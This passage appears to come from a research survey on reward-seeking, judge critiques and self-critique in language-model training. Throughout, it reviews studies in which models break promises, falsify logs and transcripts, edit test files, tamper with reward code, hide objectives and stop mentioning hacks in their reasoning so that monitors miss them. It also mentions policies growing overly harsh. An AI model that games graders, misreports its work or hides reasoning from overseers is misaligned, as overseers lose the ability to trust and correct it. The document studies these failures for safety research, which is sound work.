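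Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, however. A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, or discuss the grader at length and then ignore it. Ordinary behaviour is also inconclusive, because a reward-seeker and a model that wants to do what its developer intends will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured whether their behaviour changed to match.

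### Two copies with opposite beliefs

They did this by fine-tuning models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and meeting transcripts, that all take the same false claim for granted. The basic experiment works like this:

1. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores for list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops.
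2. In a second set, the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
3. One copy of the model learns to predict the text of the first set, and another copy learns to predict the second.
4. Both copies get the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

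where R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers ran the same comparison for two other matters of style, and with OpenAI's leadership or EU law in place of users. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents. None of them described a model acting on a preference, so the models couldn't simply imitate an example.

The opposing preference is necessary because a model that learns only the grader's taste may assume that users share it, and follow it for their sake. In early trials, something similar happened with a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. It learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and so wrote comprehensions.

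To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which on average still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, which had to overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

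### Honest when the grader wants honesty

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from the same stage of o3's training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's preference influenced later checkpoints more than early ones, whoever held the opposite preference. The results changed much less when the grader wasn't involved, for example when users disagreed with OpenAI's leadership, so later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

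The choice of quotation marks or loops is harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model needs a file-editing tool to complete a programming job, but to get the necessary permission it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, those demands are swapped.

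The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Odds show differences near 0% and 100% more clearly than percentages do. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task, rather than honesty, multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late checkpoint and by about 2 at the early one.

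The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had trained on any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty was what changed its behaviour, making it honest even though, according to the same documents, the leadership wanted the task finished. A test in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator gave the same pattern, with a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late.

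Training that rewards cheating also seems to strengthen a model's tendency to do what its grader rewards. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks marked by automatic tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their measure to these models and to the originals. The table shows how far each model's behaviour shifted towards what the grader rewards, in percentage points.

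| Model | Behaviour measured | Training in between | Shift before | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 checkpoints | Breaking a promise | Reinforcement learning for capabilities | 16 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Using comprehensions | Reinforcement learning that led to hacking | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Using comprehensions | Reinforcement learning that led to hacking | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned test files, so the hacking models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them. Kimi K2.5 shifted less, perhaps partly because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and so had little to do with a model from another company. Before seeing these results, Redwood had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and wrote about it more explicitly.

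### How far the o3 result reaches

The trend comes from one training run of one model, measured mostly on short programming tasks. Late checkpoints also recalled the documents more often than early ones, and nearly all of that recall concerned the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined whether this increased recall or several other factors could explain the trend, and found that none did. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to avoid being retrained.

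Beliefs acquired from documents can also be shallower than they look. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model defended this view even when challenged. But when it later learned to hack, it generalised as if hacking were wrong, and it behaved worse on unrelated tests than hacking models that had never trained on the documents. Documents worked much better for creating a new association than for overriding an old one. Højmark and colleagues mostly taught preferences that were new to the model, and measured its behaviour without further training, so the problem probably affects their results less, but it still makes a finding of no reward-seeking hard to trust.

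Developers also don't release such checkpoints without more training. OpenAI reports that in one test of log falsification, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% in the late checkpoint to 0.7% in the released o3, and reasoning about oversight or reward fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the log result means the model has better motives or has stopped writing its motives down. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a test in which the model is instructed to give an even number, but a hint in the prompt indicates a reward for an odd one. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, sometimes even after a warning that people would review its reasoning.

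*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by Højmark's team, includes the question of whether a reward-seeking model is harder to align. The worry is plausible because if safety training mainly updates such a model's beliefs about what graders reward, its behaviour could change again when it believes no grader is present.

### Preferences stated in a prompt

A critique reaches the policy as text in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues instead conveyed their invented preferences through thousands of memos and news articles, and they had two reasons for avoiding prompts. Many of the preferences were absurd, such as OpenAI's leaders insisting on loops, and a model might not believe a prompt that stated them. A capable model might also recognise a stated conflict between its grader and its user as a test, and act on what it thinks the testers want.

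When the prompt stated the grader's preferences, both o3 checkpoints shifted towards them wherever in the prompt they appeared, but the late checkpoint didn't shift consistently more than the early one. When the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership and the user's message stated both, the late checkpoint shifted by 48 points and the early one by 50. But the models often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt also told them to think about each party's wishes.

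GPT-5.5, a later model that had been through safety training, was more erratic. When the user's message included the grader's preferences, the model shifted towards them by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. With a short added label suggesting that the task contained a hidden bug, it shifted away from them by 9 and 5 points. In some of its reasoning, it treated the grader's preference as a trap.

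A policy in training has less reason to treat a critique this way. The critique is about the policy's own answer and doesn't describe a conflict with anyone, and following it often raises the score. The prompting results may therefore understate the effect of critiques over a whole training run, though nobody has measured this.

Training a policy to predict critiques comes closer to the main experiment. The policy learns what its critic praises and criticizes, much as the o3 checkpoints learned about graders from memos. A run with 40,000 critiques of 250 tokens each would contain 10 million tokens, about as much text as Højmark and colleagues used to teach one party's preference. But most of a normal critique is about the particular answer, whereas their documents repeated a single preference. Critiques that always recommend headings would resemble those documents more closely than critiques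 that correct sums.

Critiques also lack the opposing preference that made the experiment work. If a judge's critiques keep favoring bold summaries and the policy isn't told that users dislike them, a policy that aims to help users may infer that users like them. It would then follow the judge's preference without being a reward-seeker. A developer who sees bold summaries become more common can't tell from that alone which kind of policy training has produced, and the two would respond differently to evidence of what users want.

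### Exploiting biases that training never rewarded

Knowledge of a grader would be most dangerous if a policy could use it without first earning a reward for each exploit. Marks and colleagues tested something like this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They built a model that exploits the biases of reward models and hides that it does so, to see whether teams of auditors could find out what it was doing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) and made the model public.

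The researchers first trained the model on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models favour chocolate in recipes, film recommendations, numbers with needless decimals, and the population of any country in brackets after its name. The researchers then collected several answers to each of many ordinary requests and paired those that exploited the most biases with those that exploited the fewest. They used direct preference optimization to make the model more likely to give the first kind. They left five biases out of this second stage and removed every example in which one of the five was relevant or appeared.

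The model became more likely to exploit those five as well, as had the one built by Marks and colleagues. The model had apparently connected the rewarded behaviour with the rest of what it had read about reward models, since a mere habit of adding chocolate to recipes can't explain the change.

Under the exposure measure from earlier, each of the five biases would have scored zero in the second stage, because none ever earned a reward. A policy that knows its grader's preferences may therefore not need to find each exploit by chance. If a judge's critiques mention ten preferences and training rewards only three of them, the policy might start to satisfy all ten.

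The researchers wanted this outcome and made it easy by rewarding the model purely for exploiting biases and by presenting all the biases in their documents as one phenomenon. A real judge also rewards good work, so the result shows that such generalisation is possible, but not how often it would occur with ordinary critiques. It also depended on the kind of training, since the model didn't generalise to the five biases when Sheshadri and colleagues trained it only to imitate high-scoring answers. GRPO compares better answers with worse ones, so a policy that gets both scores and critiques is more like the model that generalised than the one that didn't.

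The documents also described a bias against admitting that training had flaws. After further training based on this bias, the model almost never revealed its aim under automated questioning, though it had readily done so before. The researchers trained this concealment deliberately, so it isn't evidence that a policy would conceal its aim on its own.

### From pleasing the grader to changing the score

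Unlike reward tampering, all of this behaviour leaves the scoring process alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Everitt and colleagues' theory of when an agent would have a reason to tamper. An agent that tries to maximise the reward its future reward function will give can gain by rewriting that function, while an agent that judges every possible future by its current reward function gains nothing from the rewrite. Developers don't build either rule into a language model directly, so only experiments can show which one a trained model's behaviour is closer to.

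The best-known early experiment is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) by Denison and colleagues. They trained a model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to a copy of its own reward code. In a small share of runs, it rewrote the code, although it had never been trained to do so.

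MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their models trained on programming tasks with flawed tests and could cheat in three ways. A program could exit with a success signal before the tests had checked anything, return an object that registers as equal to whatever the test compares it with, or add a file that changes the test report to a pass. Changing the report is plainly tampering, while returning the object is closer to giving an answer that fools a judge.

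Models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, according to Jose and Stastny's summary of the results. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the cheating largely did not spread to other behaviour. Jose and Stastny reproduced both effects with Llama 3.3 70B.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, got less consistent results with four open-weight models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They saw a lot of cheating but only patchy misalignment. One small model went on to frame a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials, while other models hardly changed.

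### Knowing how to tamper is not yet tampering

In the UK experiments, Golechha and colleagues trained all four models on about 70,000 documents describing the three ways to cheat. The models learned the methods, but before reinforcement learning they were mostly no more likely to use them unless the prompt mildly encouraged it.

During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models then learned to cheat from this knowledge alone, while both gpt-oss models did not. Because of a configuration error, the researchers also ran the same training with a prompt that described the cheating methods again and included an instruction not to use them. All four models learned to cheat in those runs. Knowledge in the weights had not been enough for the gpt-oss models, but having the description in view while they worked evidently made a difference.

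This accident is useful because it varies whether text about the scoring process is visible while keeping most of the training the same. It suggests that a critique in the prompt could lead a policy to use an exploit it already knows about but hasn't been using. However, the prompts explained the methods in detail, which an ordinary critique would rarely do, and there were only two runs per model.

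Training a model on documents that approve of cheating may also make it start cheating sooner. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, the model trained on such documents was hacking after 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run, sooner and more reliably than without the documents. The documents both described the hacks and praised them, so either the descriptions or the praise could have caused the difference.

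For critiques, it therefore matters what kind of information they contain. Knowing that a judge likes bold summaries lets a policy raise its score through its own answer, but gives it no means of altering the scoring. Suppose instead that a judge reviews a coding agent's work and writes:

> All the visible tests pass. I could not run the database tests, so I have relied on your summary of them. I found no entry for the security check in the log.

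This critique contains useful task information, since the agent should run the missing security check. It also reveals that the judge accepts the agent's summary and looks for evidence in the log. An agent optimizing only for its score could persuade the judge with an invented summary or tamper with the evidence by writing a false log entry. If the agent can't write to the log, the critique does little harm, because tampering requires access as well as knowledge and critiques provide only the knowledge. Similarly, agents couldn't change their scores once Atinafu and Cohen protected the scoring script.

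In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They already knew how to generate the codes that counted as proof of success, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the codes. So they looked for details of the scorer and developed ways to falsify the transcripts. A critique explaining why an earlier run had failed might have given them some of those details without a break-in.

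## What changes when the policy and the critic are the same model?

When a separate model writes the critiques, a developer can hide them from the policy by keeping them out of its prompts and training data. When one model writes both the answers and the critiques, the developer can still delete the text of a critique, but the ability to write it remains in the policy's weights. That ability can affect the policy's next answer even if the developer never shows it a critique.

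### Shared weights and shared context

Sharing weights is different from sharing a context. A critic shares the policy's context if it reads the conversation in which the policy wrote the answer. Two different models can share a context, and one model can grade its own answer in a fresh prompt that gives no sign of where the answer came from.

A fresh context makes a model a stricter critic of its own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The size of the blind spot is

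blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models that had not been trained for long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of the user's errors would correct only about 28% of identical errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models could correct these errors but usually didn't without prompting. Tsui attributes this to training data, because ordinary fine-tuning examples hardly ever show a reply that corrects itself.

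*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a similar leniency in ratings. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Telling a model outright that it had written the text made little difference. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just produced, so testing a critic on other models' work can make it look more reliable than it will be on its own work.

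Starting a new conversation takes almost no effort, but it can't give the critic knowledge that the policy lacks. Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

Shared weights cause a further problem if training keeps changing them. If a model is rewarded whenever its own critic approves an answer, the reward can rise because the answers improve or because training makes the critic more lenient. A critic frozen at the policy's original weights can't become more lenient, though the policy can still learn to exploit it. Some methods reward the two roles separately, as in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), where one model both reasons and writes rubrics for its reasoning. The separate reward encourages useful critiques, but both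 rewards still adjust the same weights.

### Flaws a model recognises but doesn't state

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to summarise passages, judge whether a summary had flaws, critique it and revise it. Each model learned all these tasks together, so the researchers expected it to be able to detect, when critiquing, any mistake it could detect when writing.

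People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. People found deliberately hidden flaws 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise those summaries improved faster.

The researchers also tested whether the critiques contained everything the model had noticed. The model wrote two summaries, and they picked one in either of two ways: by the model's own estimate of whether each summary had flaws, or by how serious its written criticisms were, according to people. Someone who always picked the better of N summaries would beat a single random one with probability

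1 − 1/(2N)

which is 75% for two. The model's estimates led to better choices than its critiques did, and the gap showed no sign of closing in larger models. The models apparently recognised some flaws that they couldn't or didn't put into words. People judged the results, however, and the same study shows that people miss many flaws without help.

A reward based on the written critique doesn't penalise flaws that the critique leaves out. If the policy shares the critic's weights, it may have some internal record of which flaws the critique omits. Nobody has shown that a policy uses such a record, but deleting the critiques wouldn't remove it.

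### Constitutional AI

Anthropic made self-critique part of a full training method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to produce harmful answers. The model criticised each answer according to a principle picked at random from a list of 16, then rewrote it, repeating this process four times per request. The researchers then trained a pretrained model to give the revised answers to the original requests, without the critiques.

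The critiques may have contributed little. In small models, revisions based on a critique scored better for harmlessness than revisions written directly, but there was no noticeable difference in large models. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. The instruction to remove harmful content was probably enough for a model that could already identify such content. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

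In a later stage, an AI model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, and the policy received only its scores. Policies trained for too long became overly harsh, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which helped.

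### The failures of 2023

Removing harmful content from a response is easier than finding an error in a chain of reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review their answer and answer again, with no outside information about whether they were right.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two |
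|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The models couldn't reliably distinguish right from wrong in their own reasoning, so a review was at least as likely to make a right answer wrong as to correct a wrong one. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, and asking GPT-3.5 to review its answer seems to have pushed it towards another plausible option.

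Earlier papers had reported gains because their programs checked the model's answers against the correct ones and stopped the revisions once they matched. This kept the model from changing answers that were already right, which it couldn't identify on its own. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3% in mathematics and 89.7% on the common-sense questions.

Huang, Chen and colleagues also objected that self-correction uses more computation than a single answer. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another, using nine responses in total, got 83.0% of maths problems right. Taking the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2% right.

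### What has changed since

By 2025, results were less discouraging. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that a range of open models often recovered within the same reply.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic test with five newer models and found that accuracy rose on average after a review. The gains were largest on a logic task where the model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one is straightforward. Reviewing removed 66% of the errors on average. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. A review turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most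 2.1% of cases on this task, compared with up to 13% on other tests.

Elsewhere the gains were smaller and less consistent. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, they ranged from about 1 to 7 percentage points, and only two of the five gains were statistically significant. In a word game where the model gives clues to a partner, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. On one reasoning benchmark, reviews helped more on the parts where answers were easier to check (correlation of 0.65).

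The 2023 result no longer holds as a general rule, but its explanation still fits, because self-critique works when the model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The newer study compares a reviewed answer with a single first attempt, so the objection about compute use remains unresolved. It also includes no long-form writing, where checking is hardest and developers depend most on judges.

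### A critic that predicts what will happen

In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the critic doesn't give an opinion of an answer. It predicts in words how an action will turn out. The method, NLAC, is for agents that take many steps, such as a customer-service agent that talks to a customer and changes orders in a database. One language model does every job, with a different prompt for each:

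1. As the policy, it proposes an action, such as cancelling an order straight away.
2. As the critic, it predicts what will follow. Perhaps the order gets cancelled, but the task fails because the agent never confirmed the customer's identity.
3. It turns the prediction into a critique of the action.
4. With the critique in its prompt, it proposes a better action, such as asking for the customer's email address first.
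5. Training makes the better action more likely in the original situation, without the critique.

The critic learns from what really happens. After each action, the program combines the actual next event with the model's prediction of everything after it, and trains the critic to have predicted this combined account. The two losses are

critic loss = KL( combined account ‖ critic's prediction )

policy loss = −log π(improved action | situation)

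This design lets the critic learn from single steps and old records, without waiting for whole conversations to finish. The table gives results for QwQ-32B, averaged over three runs. PPO and GRPO are standard methods of training on scores.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | NLAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics problems | 73.4% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Twenty Questions | 24.0% | 25.6% | 32.1% |
| Customer service, retail | 52% | 49% | 56% |
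| Customer service, airline | 41% | 39% | 43% |

In mathematics, the whole solution counts as one action, so there are no later steps to predict, only the score, and NLAC has no advantage. In Twenty Questions, an older method with an untrained critic did nearly as well as NLAC, at 31.8%, so training the critic mattered little there. Training seems to have mattered more in retail customer service, where the older method scored 44%.

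Hong and colleagues also checked the critic separately, by having another model turn its critiques into probabilities of success. Before training, these probabilities explained 18% of the variation in outcomes on retail tasks and 14% on airline tasks, which were not in the training data. Training raised those shares to 33% and 26%. A critic that predicted only a number did better, at 41% and 28%, but it can't suggest a better action.

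A policy can't get these customer-service results by pleasing its critic, because an agent succeeds only if the database ends up correct and it has followed the company's rules. Step 5 is the weak point, because the program trains on the improved action without testing whether it is better. If the critic wrongly predicts that customers dislike being asked for identification, the policy will learn to stop asking, until enough failures correct the critic.

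### Training only the self-evaluation

In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a judge's scores. The model answers a request, then scores its own answer from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The judge, GPT-5.4, scores the same answer without seeing the model's scores.

Training alternates between two phases. In the reinforcement learning phase, the reward is

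r = 0.7 · q + 0.3 · (1 − d/9)²

where q is the judge's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9, and d is the average difference between the model's scores and the judge's. In the other phase, the program replaces the model's five scores with the judge's and trains the model to produce them. The loss covers only those five tokens. The researchers worried that training on the whole response would pull the answers towards whatever the judge liked.

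The method used 160 prompts over 15 cycles. On a held-out set, the agreement measure (1 − d/9)² rose from 0.63 to 0.73 for Qwen3-4B, which corresponds to the average error falling from roughly 1.8 points to 1.3. In one example, a user asked why the browser in Anki, a desktop flashcard program, kept closing. The untrained model suggested clearing cookies and rated its answer 8 for helpfulness, while the judge rated it 2. The trained model's answer was mediocre, and both the model and the judge rated it 5.

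The untrained model could already predict the judge's scores to some extent. The judge's score was among the model's five most likely digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model could beat random guessing just by guessing common scores, but the result suggests that even a policy that has never seen a judge's critiques may be able to roughly predict the judge's scores.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested their mask (the restriction to five tokens) by removing it. The table shows the judge's quality scores, from 0 to 1, including scores for a version with the mask but without reinforcement learning.

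| Test | Before training | Full method | Without the mask | Mask, no reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.644 | 0.704 | 0.652 | 0.642 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.767 | 0.711 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.568 | 0.575 | 0.507 | 0.472 |
| WildBench | 0.560 | 0.567 | 0.499 | 0.464 |

Removing the mask lowered quality on all four tests. A likely cause is that the program deliberately picked answers from across the whole range of scores, so without the mask the model also learned to imitate bad ones. The drop probably didn't come from the model learning the judge's tastes, because answers that had moved towards those tastes should have scored higher with the same judge.

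The last column is a more direct test of separation, although the researchers didn't present it as one. If training on the five score tokens had not affected the answers, their quality should have stayed the same. It stayed the same on HelpSteer2 but fell by 0.08 to 0.10 on the other three tests. The mask limits which tokens the program trains on, but the update still changes weights that produce the answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because there was one run per version, the quality scores leave out any response with a badly formatted self-evaluation, and the judge preferred the original model's answers only slightly in direct comparisons.

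The full method also doesn't keep the judge's tastes out of the answers, since the judge's opinion of them carries 70% of the weight in the reinforcement learning reward. But the improvement wasn't specific to GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which took no part in training, also scored the trained model's answers higher on every test, though no people rated the answers.

### A model that rewards itself

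In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (May 2025), Simonds, Lopez and colleagues used a model's verdicts on its own answers as the only reward. Qwen 2.5 7B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 19 from 2, 3 and 7 as (7 × 3) − 2. A frozen copy of the model judged whether each answer was correct.

The researchers tried four prompts for the judge. With three of them, the judge at first rejected nearly all wrong answers, but the policy later learned to get wrong answers accepted through tricks such as deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. The fourth prompt was more explicit about what to check, and with it the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did with an exact checker. Whether the policy learned to exploit the judge therefore depended on the wording of the prompt, even for a sum that takes seconds to verify.

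As a judge, GPT-4o resisted such tricks and was less sensitive to wording. A policy trained on its verdicts improved from 50% to 67% on problems from a university integration contest, although GPT-4o itself scored 42%. GPT-4o was grading a different model, so this wasn't self-reward. The policy and the task also differed from those in the number game, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's strength.

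The result also may not hold for later models. In a fairly short run, a 7-billion-parameter policy didn't learn to fool GPT-4o as a judge of integrals, but by 2026 Liu and colleagues had trained policies of similar size that fooled stronger judges on open-ended tasks. Simonds and colleagues left open whether judges or the policies exploiting them would improve faster.

### Better checking or better evasion?

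A policy that can predict its critic may use the prediction to find and fix its mistakes, or to avoid objections without fixing anything. Suppose it expects the critic to object that its answer about why bread goes stale doesn't explain what happens to the starch. It could explain that the starch crystallises, or it could write that "complex changes in the starch" are responsible, which might satisfy the critic but tells the reader almost nothing. Both responses require predicting the objection, so a model's accuracy at predicting criticism doesn't reveal which it will choose.

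The clearest evidence for better checking comes from tasks where something other than the critic determines the result. In RLTF, where an exact check scored the puzzles, predicting critiques improved first attempts, and NLAC's critic learned from real outcomes. Evasion appears where the critic's approval is the goal, as in the essay experiment and Zhou's self-play on mathematics. Zhang, Shan and colleagues report an intermediate case. Other judges confirmed their gains in answer quality, but the gains seem to come mainly from reinforcement learning on the judge's scores, not from the self-evaluation.

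A model can also learn to agree with a judge without learning whether its answers are right. In one of Zhou's runs, the judge accepted 91% of the policy's wrong answers. A model that predicted this judge perfectly would approve 91% of its own errors and still get a perfect score for self-evaluation. Measuring how far agreement differs from correctness requires questions with known answers, but Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested only open-ended requests, with AI judges as the standard.

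## Should critiques comment on the model's reasoning or on suspected cheating?

Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that sorts dates, and it can see three tests. Its function doesn't sort anything. It recognises the three test inputs and returns the expected answers. A judge could make any of these comments:

> The function fails on any list that isn't in the tests.
>
> Matching the three tests isn't enough, although you wrote in your notes that it is.
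>
> You stored the expected answers instead of sorting the dates.

The three comments concern, in order, the finished output, the written reasoning behind it and the agent's conduct. The agent can avoid the first criticism only by writing a better function. It can avoid the second by sorting the dates or by leaving the remark out of its notes next time. Leaving things out of the notes also avoids the third if the judge found its evidence there, but not if the evidence was in the code.

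This matters because developers use written reasoning to detect cheating. A monitor, which can be a person or another model, reads the reasoning for signs of shortcuts. This works only as long as the reasoning is informative.

### The Gemini 4 Argon training error

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google estimated the effect by analysing a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from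 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the reasoning mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Someone counting only the words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

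Mentions of hacking stayed about level in a comparable run after the reasoning was no longer visible. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but it doesn't show that the penalty also caused the rise in hacking, which may have happened anyway.

Dragan and Popa cite this case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The penalty made the reasoning look better, but the shortcuts continued, and one of the main ways of noticing them became less reliable.

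Other developers have made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected three models before anyone noticed. A developer who wants to hide reasoning from the judge therefore has to check that the training code actually hides it.

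### When the judge sees only the output

Keeping the reasoning away from the judge doesn't guarantee that it stays informative, because GRPO applies the output's score to the reasoning too. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens when that score rewards the wrong thing. They trained three open-weight models on three tasks:

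- The prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it.
- The model had to compare two answers that people had rated as equally good, but the reward favoured the one from a Gemini model over the one from a Claude model.
- The model had to solve a programming problem, but the reward went to programs that passed some tests and failed at least one.

By the end of training, the models with the wrong reward hacked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for control models trained on the same prompts with the correct reward. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer, flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the comparison task, a stronger monitor caught no more hacks than a weaker one, because the reasoning contained so little evidence of hacking.

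Nobody had penalised the reasoning in these runs. It mostly discussed the task as the prompt described it, while training changed what the model did. In Google's case, by contrast, a penalty suppressed remarks the model had been making. Feedback on outputs may leave existing remarks intact, as in Google's comparison run, and still teach new behaviour that the model never mentions. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints in their prompts without a proportional increase in how often they mention doing so.

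Yan and Hewitt used rewards that directly contradicted the prompts, which real rewards rarely do. But when they removed the word limit from the prompt, so that nothing contradicted the reward, detection was still poor on average.

### How far the lesson applies to critiques

Google's error involved a numerical penalty, and the model never read a critique. To see what carries over, compare two judges. One reads the reasoning and the code, and rejects 80% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions but only 20% of the others. The other reads only the code and rejects 40% of both kinds. (These rates are invented.)

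| What the judge reads | Mentioned shortcuts that earn a reward | Unmentioned shortcuts that earn a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and code | 20% | 80% |
| Code only | 60% | 60% |

If 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned at first, as in Google's run, the judge that reads the reasoning initially rejects 73% of all shortcuts, while the judge that reads only code rejects 40%. But the judge that reads the reasoning also rewards unmentioned shortcuts four times as often as mentioned ones, which gives the policy an incentive to stop mentioning them. If training eventually removed all the mentions, that judge would reject only 20% of shortcuts. The judge that reads only code creates no such incentive and would still reject 40%.

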